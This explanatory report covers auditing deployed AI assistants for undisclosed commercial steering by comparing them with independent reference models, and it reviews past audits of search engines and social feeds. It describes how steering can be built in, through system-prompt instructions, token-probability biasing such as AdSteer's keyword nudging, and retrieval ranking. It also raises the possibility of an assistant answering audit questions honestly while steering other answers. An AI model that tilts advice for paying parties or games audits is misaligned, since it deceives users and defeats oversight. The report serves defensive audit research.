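# Using independent reference models to detect commercial steering in deployed assistants

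## What commercial steering is and why detecting it needs a comparison

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for shopping advice, among other things. The company that runs an assistant can tilt its answers towards a product, a business partner or a point of view. *Commercial steering* is an undisclosed tilt that serves the company or a paying third party rather than the user. An outside auditor can look for it by asking the assistant and a *reference model*, a language model that the company does not control, the same questions and measuring how much their answers differ.

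Suppose a user asks an assistant which running shoe to buy, and it recommends one from Brand A, giving sensible reasons about cushioning and fit. Brand A may make the best shoe for most runners. It may be the best-known brand, mentioned most often in the forums and magazines the model learned from. Or it may have paid for the recommendation. The answer would read the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone why the assistant chose Brand A.

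Assistants pick their words partly at random, so asking the same question again may bring up a different brand. Asking a hundred times will show how often the assistant favours Brand A, but not how often it would have done so with no money involved, which is what the auditor needs to know.

### The layers of a deployed assistant

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper on hidden adjustments to chatbots, emphasizes the difference between a model and the system that a company builds around it. A *deployed assistant* is the whole system: the model, its hidden instructions, web search, filters and the screen on which the answer appears. A commercial preference could enter at any of these points and would work differently at each.

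A preference for one brand can enter the model during pretraining, when the developer feeds it a large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers (parameters, or weights) until it predicts well which word comes next. If Brand A appears in that text more often than its rivals, and in more favourable contexts, the model will tend to reproduce the pattern. An operator who wanted this result could add a partner's catalogue to the text or remove unfavourable reviews. This would be a slow and imprecise way to promote products, and undoing it could mean training the model again.

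Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer shows it example answers, then rewards replies that raters or automatic scorers prefer. Anyone who sets the reward can make revenue part of it. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build advertising into generated text, describes one published design that already trains a model to balance advertising income against user experience. The drawback is that the model becomes tied to a fixed list of advertisers and needs retraining whenever the list changes.

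The *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and normally hides from the user, is much easier to alter. A line such as "prefer Brand A where suitable" takes seconds to write, and models tend to comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models, gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. But the operator has less control over the response because the wording depends on the model, which, as Lin and colleagues note, often omits or garbles the brand name.

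Many assistants also search the web before they answer, rank the pages they find and pass the top few to the model. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) split the chance of a recommendation into two factors: the chance that the search returns a given set of pages, and the chance that the model recommends the product after reading them. Payment can influence the recommendation through the search alone. If the ranking favours pages from a shoe maker that has paid, the model can summarise those pages faithfully and still give a biased answer. To check this directly, an auditor would need the search index or the ranking scores, which outsiders rarely get.

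Then comes word selection. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and separate software draws one from that distribution. The operator can change the odds before the draw without touching the model at all. In the scheme that Lin and colleagues study, the software multiplies the probability of a sponsor's tokens by a factor and rescales everything so that the total is still one:

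$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\,e^{b} \quad \text{for a sponsor's token } v,$$

where $P(v)$ is the original probability, $P'(v)$ the new one and $b$ the strength of the push. To put invented numbers on it, if Brand A's name had a 10% chance and $b$ is 1.1, the factor is about 3 and the new chance is 25%. Every rival remains possible.

AdSteer, their working version, is subtler than this. It leaves the probabilities alone until the model, on its own, starts writing something that matches the beginning of a sponsor's keyword. It then nudges the model to finish the phrase and stops intervening. The reward used to train the nudging module is 3.0 for mentioning a brand such as Nike and 1.2 for a phrase such as "running shoes". In one test, on a search for herbal supplements for bloating, the sponsored product appeared as an ordinary entry in a list of recommendations. Lin and colleagues had a language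 model grade the results for credibility and absence of bias, on a scale with a maximum of 90. On shopping-type searches, the AdSteer answers in their main comparison scored between 77 and 84, against 35 to 38 for cruder methods that put the ads in the prompt or pasted them into a finished answer. Human shoppers may notice more than the model grader did, but the scores suggest that an answer looks more impartial when the ad is better blended into it, which makes steering harder to catch by reading answers one at a time.

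The *interface*, the website or app that consumers use, comes last. It determines which product card comes first, which shoe gets a photograph and a "buy" button, and what follow-up question appears under the reply. The text of a reply can be even-handed while the cards below it favor some products over others. Software developers reach the model by a separate route, the *API*, so an auditor who tests only the API will miss whatever the interface adds.

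These layers are hard to tell apart from outside, and Camargo gives a short proof of this for word selection. Let $P$ be the model's own distribution over next words, and $Q$ any other distribution that uses only words $P$ already allows. If the software adds $\log(Q/P)$ to the model's score for each word, the output follows $Q$ exactly. So a neutral model whose scores are adjusted by software and a model that learned the preference in training can give identical answers, however many questions the auditor asks. Comparison can therefore show that one product answers differently from another, but identifying the responsible layer takes other evidence. Camargo says explicitly that this shows what is feasible, and the paper offers no evidence that any major provider is doing it.

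### Product placement, viewpoint skew and their neighbours

Commercial steering takes two main forms. *Product placement* makes a product or brand appear more often, higher up or in a better light. Favourable presentation is easy to overlook. Camargo points out that an operator can pair a favoured name with words like "reliable", or let the assistant mention competitors' drawbacks while omitting the favourite's equivalent ones. Brand A could benefit considerably from an assistant that never ranks its shoes first but always mentions that other brands' shoes wear out quickly.

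*Viewpoint skew* is a systematic tilt in how an assistant presents one side of a contested question. It need not involve a product. Qiu and Mei give the example of a user who asks about retirement planning and gets an answer that subtly favours actively managed investments over index funds. An answer about regulating an industry could also be skewed by focusing on consumer protection or on compliance costs, even if every statement in it is true. Such skew counts as commercial steering only if the operator introduced it, or had it introduced, to benefit itself or someone paying it, and did not tell the user. Much skew presumably arises in other ways.

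Commercial steering differs from several things that resemble it. A labelled advertisement beside the answer is not steering because it is disclosed, though it may give the operator a motive to steer. Sellers also write reviews and forum posts for assistants to find and repeat, a practice that *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) examines. The operator may be a victim of this practice rather than responsible for it. A model may also favour the famous shoe merely because people online do. Nobody intended that bias or is paying for it, though the brand benefits.

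The definition includes an operator that favours its own products without disclosing it, even though no outside party pays it to do so. Qiu and Mei observe that paid influence, self-favouring and manipulation by outsiders have similar visible effects but call for different remedies (disclosure rules, competition law and better platform security respectively). An auditor who misidentifies the cause will therefore also misidentify the remedy.

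### What OpenAI promises, and why the ads cannot confirm it

ChatGPT is the largest current test of these distinctions. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads there to logged-in adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published when the ads began, states under the heading "answer independence" that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company promises to optimise answers for helpfulness, label every ad as sponsored and keep ads visually separate from the reply. It chooses ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads.

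Alongside that promise, OpenAI now has a large advertising business. On 31 August 2026, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the business's annualised run rate, which is recent income projected over a full year, at $1 billion. It reported tens of thousands of advertisers and more than a billion weekly users, repeated the promise, and announced plans for businesses to reach users "in more native ways". EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the chief financial officer's figure of $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays.

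Qiu and Mei collected other operators' positions on advertising as of May 2026. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer. Perplexity maintains that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic has ruled out both ads in Claude and unsolicited product placements. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the generated text. That is mildly reassuring, but they surveyed official documentation, which does not include undisclosed steering.

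An outsider can't check OpenAI's promise by studying the ads alone, because the promise is about the reply. Such studies can answer other questions. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), for instance, examines who sees the ads. An auditor could also verify that each ad is labelled and sits outside the reply. But the same labelled ad for Brand A can appear under an answer that recommends Brand A on merit or under one that someone has tilted, and the screen looks the same in both cases. A tilted answer can also look the same as one given on merit when there is no ad.

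OpenAI's account of its engineering does not settle the question either. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an ad-selection system that runs separately from the system that writes replies and reads the conversation to find a match. Information therefore flows from the chat to the ads, but the worry is that advertising influences the replies, which could happen through training or a system prompt long before any ad is chosen. The separation may well be real and the promise kept, but an outsider can't confirm either from this description.

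The outside firms that have started checking ChatGPT's ads won't settle the question either. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the work of Integral Ad Science, a company that tells advertisers whether their ads run next to suitable content. Its customers are the brands, and its reports cover the content around the ad, not whether the user got unbiased advice.

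Users are poor at detecting commercial steering. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which 49% of participants failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's answers. Even a user who spots the brand name cannot know what would have appeared in its place.

### The gap

That missing alternative is the heart of the problem, and Qiu and Mei build their definition of commercial influence around it. For them the influence on a product is the probability that the system recommends it with the commercial intervention, minus the probability that the same system would recommend it without. The operator could measure both. An outsider sees only the first, because the unsteered version of the assistant is not on offer and may not exist. The reference model stands in for it:

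$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{assistant}} - p_{\text{reference}}$$

Each $p$ is an outcome rate, the share of answers in which some outcome occurs, and both rates come from the same questions. The auditor chooses the outcome beforehand, such as "the answer names Brand A" or "Brand A comes first". Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor asks 200 questions about running shoes, and Brand A appears in 124 of the assistant's answers and 90 of the reference's. The rates are 62% and 45%, a gap of 17 percentage points.

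It is tempting to read those 17 points as the amount of steering. Write $p_0$ for the rate at which the assistant would name Brand A if nobody had steered it, and the trouble becomes visible:

$$\text{gap} = (p_{\text{assistant}} - p_0) + (p_0 - p_{\text{reference}})$$

The first bracket is the steering, and the second is the ordinary difference between two products that different people built from different data. If the unsteered assistant would have named Brand A 58% of the time, steering accounts for 4 points and mismatch for the other 13. Mismatch can also hide steering. If the unsteered rate was 28% and steering raised it to 45%, the gap is zero and the auditor finds nothing, even though steering added 17 points. Asking more questions corrects neither mistake, because it measures the gap more precisely without showing how much each bracket contributes.

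An auditor has to settle several things before treating a gap as evidence of commercial steering. They must choose a model that can reasonably stand in for $p_0$ and consider whether it might share the assistant's tilt. They must also word the questions carefully and decide how to score the answers, which is fairly easy for a brand name and much harder for a slanted argument. A gap could also come from a newer model, a different search engine, a seller who has flooded the web with reviews, or chance. The number of answers needed to detect a gap of 17 points may be far too small to detect one of 4. The auditor would also be wise to test the whole procedure on an assistant they have steered on purpose, since a method that misses known steering can't show that another assistant is free of it. A firm might also recognise the auditor's questions and have its assistant answer only those honestly.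 If a gap survives all of these checks, someone still has to show that it favours whoever was paying.

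## What audits of Google, YouTube and Facebook compared

Researchers audited search engines and social media feeds from outside for years before assistants became popular, and they too lacked an untouched version of the system to compare against. Each team had to choose another baseline, such as another account, another wording of the query or the company's own written rules. The number a team reports means little to a reader who doesn't know which baseline it used.

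In one early case, people detected commercial steering without an outside comparison. American Airlines owned SABRE, a booking system through which travel agents searched for many airlines' flights. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the airline's staff chose sorting rules that favoured its own flights, a practice they called "screen science". Agents and competitors noticed because the flight at the top was often much longer and more expensive than others on offer. The airline's president then told Congress that preferential display was the reason for building the system. Flights are easy to compare because they have a duration and a price. Running shoes and pension advice are harder to compare, and an assistant doesn't usually list the options it passed over.

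### Types of audit

Sandvig and colleagues borrowed the word "audit" from a method that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Only the names differ, so they explain any consistent difference in replies. Their paper describes five ways to audit an online platform similarly.

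In a *code audit*, researchers read the algorithm. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that this would help much even if companies agreed to it, because what an algorithm does depends on the data it runs on. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. A *noninvasive user audit* collects what ordinary users saw, by survey or by asking them to share their results. A *scraping audit* sends the platform many automated queries. Neither involves random assignment, so if poorer users get worse search results, for example, researchers can't establish the cause.

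The remaining designs give the researcher control over who is asking. A *sock puppet* is an account that researchers run to imitate a user, and a *sock puppet audit* compares puppets that differ in some chosen respect. A *crowdsourced audit* pays people to do what the puppets do. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourced audits, largely because they feared that automated accounts would break a US law against unauthorised computer access.

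They wanted audits to check, among other things, for "payola", where a distributor recommends some content because it earns more from it. This is very close to commercial steering. The best-known audits mostly studied related questions, but an auditor of assistants can use the same kinds of comparison.

### Google

Two people who run the same Google search may see different results for reasons unrelated to what Google knows about them. Google may have updated its index between the two searches, sent them to different data centres, or included one person in an experiment. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues set out to measure how much of the difference came from what Google knew about the user. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts and had each person's browser run the same 80 searches. For each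 search, two scripts logged in to fresh accounts with almost no history and ran it at the same moment.

The second fresh account is the clever part. Both scripts did the same thing at the same time, so any disagreement between them had to be noise. The team subtracted that noise from the disagreement between the real user and a control:

$$\text{personalisation} = \Pr(\text{user} \neq \text{control}) - \Pr(\text{control} \neq \text{second control})$$

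Each term is the probability that two accounts see different results at the same position on the page. The difference was 11.7% on Google and 15.8% in a parallel test with 100 Bing users. With only one control, the team would have counted noise as personalisation too.

The researchers used the normal web page because a search engine's API sometimes returns different results. They also waited 11 minutes between searches because they had found that one Google search could influence the next. For example, a search for "hawaii" followed by one for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up the chain's shops in Hawaii, although the computer was in Boston.

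The controls still did not match the users perfectly. The volunteers' searches had to travel unencrypted through the researchers' server, while the scripts used Google's encrypted site. In a pilot, the team measured the overlap between pairs of result lists with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of results on both lists divided by the number on either. Two encrypted searches scored 0.998 on average, and an encrypted and an unencrypted one scored 0.95. Hannák and colleagues judged this effect to be smaller than the noise. This is true of the order of the results, which was already noisy, but not of which results appeared. Some of the 11.7% may therefore come from the difference in encryption, although Google also switched off some personalisation on the unencrypted site, which would lower the figure.

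To find out which facts about a user affected search results, the researchers created accounts that differed in only one feature. For gender, they used four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account to measure noise. Each account ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only being logged in and the computer's location made a measurable difference. They also tested DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalise results, and found no noticeable personalisation. This is some evidence that the method doesn't detect personalisation where there is none.

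This design can't detect a preference that Google applies to everybody. If Google put its own flight service first for all users, the volunteer and both controls would see it there, and the subtraction would remove it. Detecting it requires a comparison with something outside Google. But Hannák and colleagues declined to compare one engine's results with another's because the engines might cover topics differently, an objection that also applies to a reference model.

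*How We Analyzed Google’s Search Results* (2020), by the news organisation The Markup, looked for a preference that Google might apply to all users. The Markup ran 15,269 trending searches on a simulated iPhone X and measured how much of the page Google gave to its own material. Google's material took up 41% of the first page and 62.6% of the first screen, the part a user sees before scrolling. In one search out of five, the first screen had no ordinary link to an outside site.

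Google's share of the first screen depends on what counts as Google's content. The Markup counted links to Google services and YouTube, as well as text in Google's answer boxes that does not link anywhere. Google objected that quick facts and suggested searches are there to help users. The Markup recalculated its figures under several other definitions, and Google had the largest share of the first screen under all of them.

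That addresses the definitions but not the missing baseline. Nobody knows how much of the page a search engine with no other services to promote would give to its own answers. The share is unlikely to be zero, since Bing and DuckDuckGo also show answer boxes. Running the same searches on those engines would have given a rough baseline, though with the problem that Hannák and colleagues pointed out. The 62.6% figure describes the page well, but it can't distinguish self-favouring from a design that users like. The US Federal Trade Commission, which closed an investigation of Google in 2013, thought the second explanation plausible.

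Edelman and Lai found a better comparison in an oddity of Google's software. When Google launched its flight-search box, the box appeared for searches such as "cheap flights from sfo to san" but not for "cheaper flights from sfo to san". People who type "cheaper" presumably want much the same thing, so their searches show roughly what would have happened without the box. *Google's Exclusive Flight Search OneBox with Zhenyu Lai* describes how the two compared clicks on thousands of such searches before and after the launch. This is a form of *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same period. The subtraction cancels out any lasting difference between people who type "cheap" and people who type "cheaper".

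In Edelman and Lai's working paper, the box cut clicks on unpaid results by 65% and raised clicks on paid links by 85%. The published version, *Design of Search Engine Services* (2016), puts the rise in paid clicks at "more than half" and the fall in unpaid clicks at about the same amount. The size of the effect evidently depends on the analysis, but the direction is striking in both versions because advertisers pay Google for clicks on paid links.

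In March 2024 Google removed its flight box from search results in the EU to comply with the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to favour their own services. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared web traffic in France, Germany, Italy and Spain with traffic in the UK and the US, where the box stayed. Visits to low-cost airlines from unpaid search results rose by 14–28% on desktop computers and 8–22% on phones. Large network airlines and the biggest comparison sites, such as Skyscanner, gained little or nothing. Google added two new boxes of links to airlines and comparison sites on the same day, so these figures measure the effect of the whole redesign rather than of the removal alone.

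Removing a favoured product does not always help its rivals. Calzada and colleagues cite work by Pape and Rossi on Google's removal of clickable maps from European results. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by 21%, and total use of Google Maps did not change, because people who wanted it searched for it. If a company favours its own product but users would have chosen it anyway, the steering measured against the unsteered rate may be close to zero.

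### YouTube

The concern about YouTube was mostly political. People worried that its recommendation algorithm pulls viewers towards extreme videos. Audits have reached opposite conclusions about this depending on what they compared, which makes them useful examples for anyone auditing assistants for viewpoint skew.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds apiece. The team estimated a video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter, using

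$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L},$$

where $R$ and $L$ count the well-known right-wing and left-wing accounts that those people followed. The puppets then recorded what YouTube offered them on the homepage, and followed its "up next" suggestions for 20 videos.

YouTube's recommendations clearly reflected the puppets' politics. The first video on the homepage was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Following the suggestions hardly made them more extreme. For the very-right puppets, the average slant of the videos that matched their politics moved from 0.77 to 0.79. But the share of suggestions from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% to 2.5% after ten videos.

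Haroon and colleagues compared puppets with one another, which shows well enough that viewing history changes the recommendations. They also suggest that the algorithm has a right-wing bias, partly because the very-right puppets got more congenial videos than the very-left ones and partly because the centrist puppets saw more right-leaning videos than moderate ones. That inference needs an assumption about what a neutral YouTube would recommend. If right-wing channels produced more videos, or more popular ones, a recommender with no political bias might also treat the two sides differently. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion, but it sorted its bots by a different political scheme, so the two results are hard to compare.

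Another drawback of puppets that always accept the next suggestion, which Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, is that real people don't behave that way. The puppets show where the algorithm leads, but not where the viewer would have gone without it. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

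1. Take 120 videos that a real person watched, in order.
2. Have four bots, each with its own account, watch the first 60. YouTube now has the same information about all four, and no reason to treat them differently.
3. Let one bot carry on with the person's next 60 videos. The other three stop copying the person and obey a rule for 60 videos: one always takes the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
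4. Score the politics of what each bot watched in the second half, and subtract.

Since the bots share a history, the only thing that differs in the second half is who does the choosing:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

Here $y_{\text{user}}$ is the average partisanship of the videos the person chose, and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the average for the videos a *counterfactual bot* reached by following recommendations. Suppose, with invented scores, that a right-wing viewer's own choices average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.12. An ordinary puppet audit would measure only the 0.12, which shows that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to right-wing viewers. But comparing it with the 0.20 shows that this viewer would have watched less partisan videos by following the recommendations. If the bot had averaged 0.30, the recommender would have been pushing the viewer further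 right.

The team did this for 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, and repeated most of the runs because two identical bots don't get identical recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those watched by the people they had copied. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right video in the person's history. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching the videos in a moderate person's history. Far-right suggestions nearly vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

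This is the most careful of these comparisons, but its control only approximates a person without a recommender. The real viewers made their choices on a YouTube that was already recommending videos to them, so some of the measured preference may be the effect of earlier recommendations. The results apply only to desktop viewing and to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

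The findings of Haroon and colleagues and of Hosseinmardi and colleagues are more compatible than their reputations suggest. Haroon and colleagues report that the slant of the top homepage video rose by only 0.58 for each point of slant in the training videos, so recommendations leaned the viewer's way, but less strongly than the viewing history did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found roughly the same with their counterfactual bots. YouTube can both recommend partisan videos and moderate partisan viewers, because the first claim is based on comparing viewers with each other and the second on comparing a viewer with the algorithm.

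### Facebook

Advertising gives an outsider more control, since anyone can buy an ad and decide what it contains. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out whether the company shows ads to a skewed audience even when the advertiser does not ask for one. They gave different ads the same target audience and compared who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

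All the ads were eligible to reach the same people, so the skew must have arisen after the advertiser placed them. Competition between advertisers is one of several possible causes. When the team ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% men at high ones, presumably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. Another possible cause is how users respond to the ads. If men click more on lumber ads, Facebook may learn to show those ads to men.

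To separate the effect of viewers' reactions from that of Facebook's own prediction about an ad, the team made images that were over 98% transparent. They looked like blank white squares to a person, but a computer could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these ads differently depending on the hidden picture. Viewers could not have reacted to something they couldn't see, so software must have classified the image and predicted whom it would suit. The experiment shows that Facebook's system caused a skew, but not that anyone at Facebook wanted it.

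Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, compared Google's and Facebook's decisions about ads with the companies' own written policies. Before the 2018 US elections, both companies restricted who could buy political ads. Seven volunteers posted 477 software-generated ads that were not political but could be mistaken for political ads: ads for music albums by artists who shared a surname with a candidate, visits to national parks, and Veterans Day parades. Any refusal on election grounds was a mistake under the company's own policy. Google blocked none of 239 ads, and Facebook blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2%. Seven volunteers were enough partly because the software used simulations to calculate beforehand how many ads they would need to detect a difference of five percentage points. The researchers also published their analysis code before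 collecting any data, so they could not choose a test afterwards to get a more favorable result.

Nearly all of Facebook's mistakes involved parks and parades. It blocked 17.5% of the park ads and 4.9% of the parade ads. Facebook refused seven left-leaning ads and three right-leaning ones. The team found no evidence of political bias, but with ten refusals they could have detected only a very large bias. Google refused no ads in 239 attempts, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, by the method Matias and colleagues used for their margins of error.

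Checking a product against a written rule is attractive because it requires no second product and no guess about what counts as neutral. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers is harder to use this way, because a breach would be harder to spot from the answer itself than a wrongly blocked park ad is.

### What carries over to assistants

Hannák and colleagues' method of using a second control account can be applied to assistants almost unchanged. An auditor can ask an assistant each question from two identical fresh accounts at the same moment, and treat the difference between the answers as noise that any other difference has to exceed. Their other precautions apply too, including the use of the normal interface. The Hawaii mistake could easily recur with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. These methods all assume that the company doesn't change the system during the audit,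 but Facebook changed its feed during a study of the 2020 US election.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) extends matched-pair audits from scripted puppets on YouTube to accounts run by language models on X. The study used 1,120 accounts with 14 invented personalities. Accounts with the same personality followed the same instructions and differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. In older audits, "young" and "old" puppets often behaved differently too, so nobody could tell whether the platform was reacting to age or behaviour. Averaged over all personalities, the effects of age, gender and location were mostly indistinguishable from zero, but they varied in size and direction between personalities, which the average alone would not have shown.

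Paired accounts can also expose commercial content that carries no label. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with a minor and an adult who shared the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. TikTok showed the minors few formal ads and, as EU law requires, did not match them to the minors' interests. Promotional videos that their creators had failed to label matched those interests more closely than any other kind of advertising. The sample was small and software classified the videos, but an auditor who had checked only the formal ads would have concluded that TikTok was complying. Researchers have begun to use sock puppets to study ChatGPT's ads too.

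Comparing pairs of accounts can't detect favouritism that applies to every user, whether in an assistant or a search engine. If the operator favours Brand A for everyone, Brand A will appear in both accounts' results. Buying ads partly solves this, because the auditor then knows who paid and when, and can check whether the answers change after a purchase. Buying ads would not reveal a deal that someone else made before the audit began.

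To detect a preference that applies to every user, an auditor needs to know what the output would have been without it. This is much easier for feeds than for assistants, because a feed ranks posts that already exist, and a researcher can rank the same posts another way. X offers its own alternative, a chronological feed of followed accounts, and Morosini and colleagues found more toxic and right-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed than in that one. Where a platform offers no such alternative, researchers can build one. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes models that predict what TikTok would have recommended if it had used only likes, views, followers and similar figures. The researchers then compared the political skew of the predicted feed with that of the recommendations their bots received.

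An assistant writes a new answer each time, so the auditor has no pool of posts to put in a fairer order, such as by date or popularity. The stand-in for the unsteered assistant therefore has to write its own answers to the same questions, many times over. Human experts could do this for a handful of questions, but for hundreds, the practical choice is another language model.

Comparing the answers is harder too. The Jaccard index works on search results because a link is either on both lists or it isn't, whereas two assistants can recommend the same shoe in different words, or name the same three shoes but differ greatly in how favorably they describe one of them. The reference model also has its own tendencies, which remain in the measured difference because it produces only one side of the comparison. In the audit of X, a language model played the user on both sides of each comparison,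 so its tendencies largely cancelled out.

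## Choosing the reference

The reference model's rate stands in for $p_0$, the assistant's unsteered rate. Every candidate reference differs from the unsteered assistant in some way, so auditors need to know what the differences are and choose which ones to accept.

### The parts of the gap

Six things can push the two outcome rates apart, and they roughly add up:

$$\text{gap} = S + K + T + P + W + \varepsilon$$

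$S$ is the steering. $K$ is the difference in what the two models learned about brands in pretraining, and how recently. $T$ covers ordinary differences in later training, such as one developer's raters liking short lists of famous names. $P$ is the effect of different system prompts, which can matter even without a commercial purpose, since an instruction to be brief may cut a list of five shoes to two. $W$ is the effect of web search, because the two systems may read different pages or only one may search. $\varepsilon$ is noise from random word choice.

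In the earlier running-shoe example, steering accounted for 4 points of the gap and mismatch for 13. Those 13 points might consist of 9 from knowledge, 5 from web search, 1 from the system prompt and −2 from later training. The sum is approximate because the parts interact (a system prompt that makes the assistant search more often also makes $W$ matter more), but it is accurate enough for comparing references.

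Commercial steering occurs in the same layers as ordinary differences between models, such as training and the system prompt. If the reference shares one of these layers with the assistant, comparing them removes the ordinary differences in that layer but also hides any steering there. A closely related reference can therefore miss a lot of steering, while a more distant one misses less but differs from the assistant in more ways that have nothing to do with steering.

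| Reference | Knowledge | Later training | System prompt | Web search | Steering it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights run by someone else | Cancels | Cancels | Remains | Remains | Anything trained into the weights |
| Provider's own API | Cancels if the model is the same | Cancels if the model is the same | Remains | Cancels in part | Anything in the weights or applied to both routes |
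| Ad-free paid tier | Cancels if the model is the same | Cancels if the model is the same | Probably cancels | Probably cancels | Anything applied to every tier |
| Archived answers from before advertising | Cancels until the model changes | Cancels until the model changes | Cancels until the prompt changes | Remains, as the web changes | Anything that began before the archive |
| Independent open-weight model | Remains | Remains | Remains | Cancels if the reference reads the same pages | Preferences inherited from the assistant |
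| Fully open model | Remains, but the auditor can inspect the data | Remains, but the auditor can inspect the data | Remains | Cancels if the reference reads the same pages | Inherited preferences, though these are easier to trace |
| Reference panel | Averages out in part | Averages out in part | Remains | Cancels if the panel reads the same pages | Preferences the whole panel shares |
| Expert ratings, price or market share | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | A push that only brings a brand up to the yardstick |

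The table has no column for noise because no choice of reference cancels it, but collecting more answers reduces it. Giving the reference model the pages that the assistant cited removes $W$, but it would also hide any search engine bias towards paying partners, so it helps to run the comparison both with and without those pages.

### Relatives of the assistant

If an assistant runs on an open-weight model, an auditor can download the weights or pay another company to run them, then compare that model's answers with the assistant's. Any difference must come from noise or from something outside the model. DeepSeek's app allows this comparison, but ChatGPT doesn't, because OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT models private.

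The comparison works only if the other host is running the same weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. The test uses 20 to 25 prompts, collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, and counts how many characters match, position by position, in pairs of answers. If answers from the same source match each other better than they match answers from the other source, the sources probably differ. One host's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

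Hosts have innocent reasons to alter a model, such as storing its parameters less precisely to save money. The test detects any change, so a positive result is not evidence of steering. But because the host may have altered the model, an auditor who rents the reference should test it first or run the weights directly. The test cost Gao and colleagues less than a dollar per audit.

The provider's own API is more convenient and works for closed models too. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), a study of brand bias in AI search, warns that the API may omit system prompts and other features of the consumer interface. That omission is useful here, because a hidden instruction that exists only in the consumer product would make its answers differ from the API's. An innocent instruction could also make them differ, so the next section considers how much the two normally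 differ.

With ChatGPT, an auditor could also ask the same question at the same time on a tier with ads and on a more expensive, ad-free subscription. If advertising affects only the answers of people who see ads, this is probably the best comparison available, because so much else stays the same. But the more expensive tier may run a stronger model, and Camargo lists product tier, region and account state among the things that can change how a single model behaves. Comparing tiers also can't reveal a preference that the company applies to every customer, a limit it shares with comparing paired accounts on a search engine.

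Archived answers avoid that problem if the archive is old enough. ChatGPT's answers from January 2026, for example, predate its ads. Gao and colleagues suggest the same approach for APIs, saving a sample now to use later as the reference. But an archive only covers questions whose answers someone saved at the time. The model may also have changed since, shops now sell different shoes, and a company may start steering before it starts showing ads. Still, an archive can't be made retrospectively, and it is easy to start one now for assistants that carry no ads.

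### Price, ratings and market share

Some references don't involve a model, and price is the most convincing of these when products are nearly interchangeable. If an assistant recommends a sponsored flight that costs twice as much as a similar one, that is a problem regardless of what other assistants recommend. Travel agents caught SABRE in much the same way.

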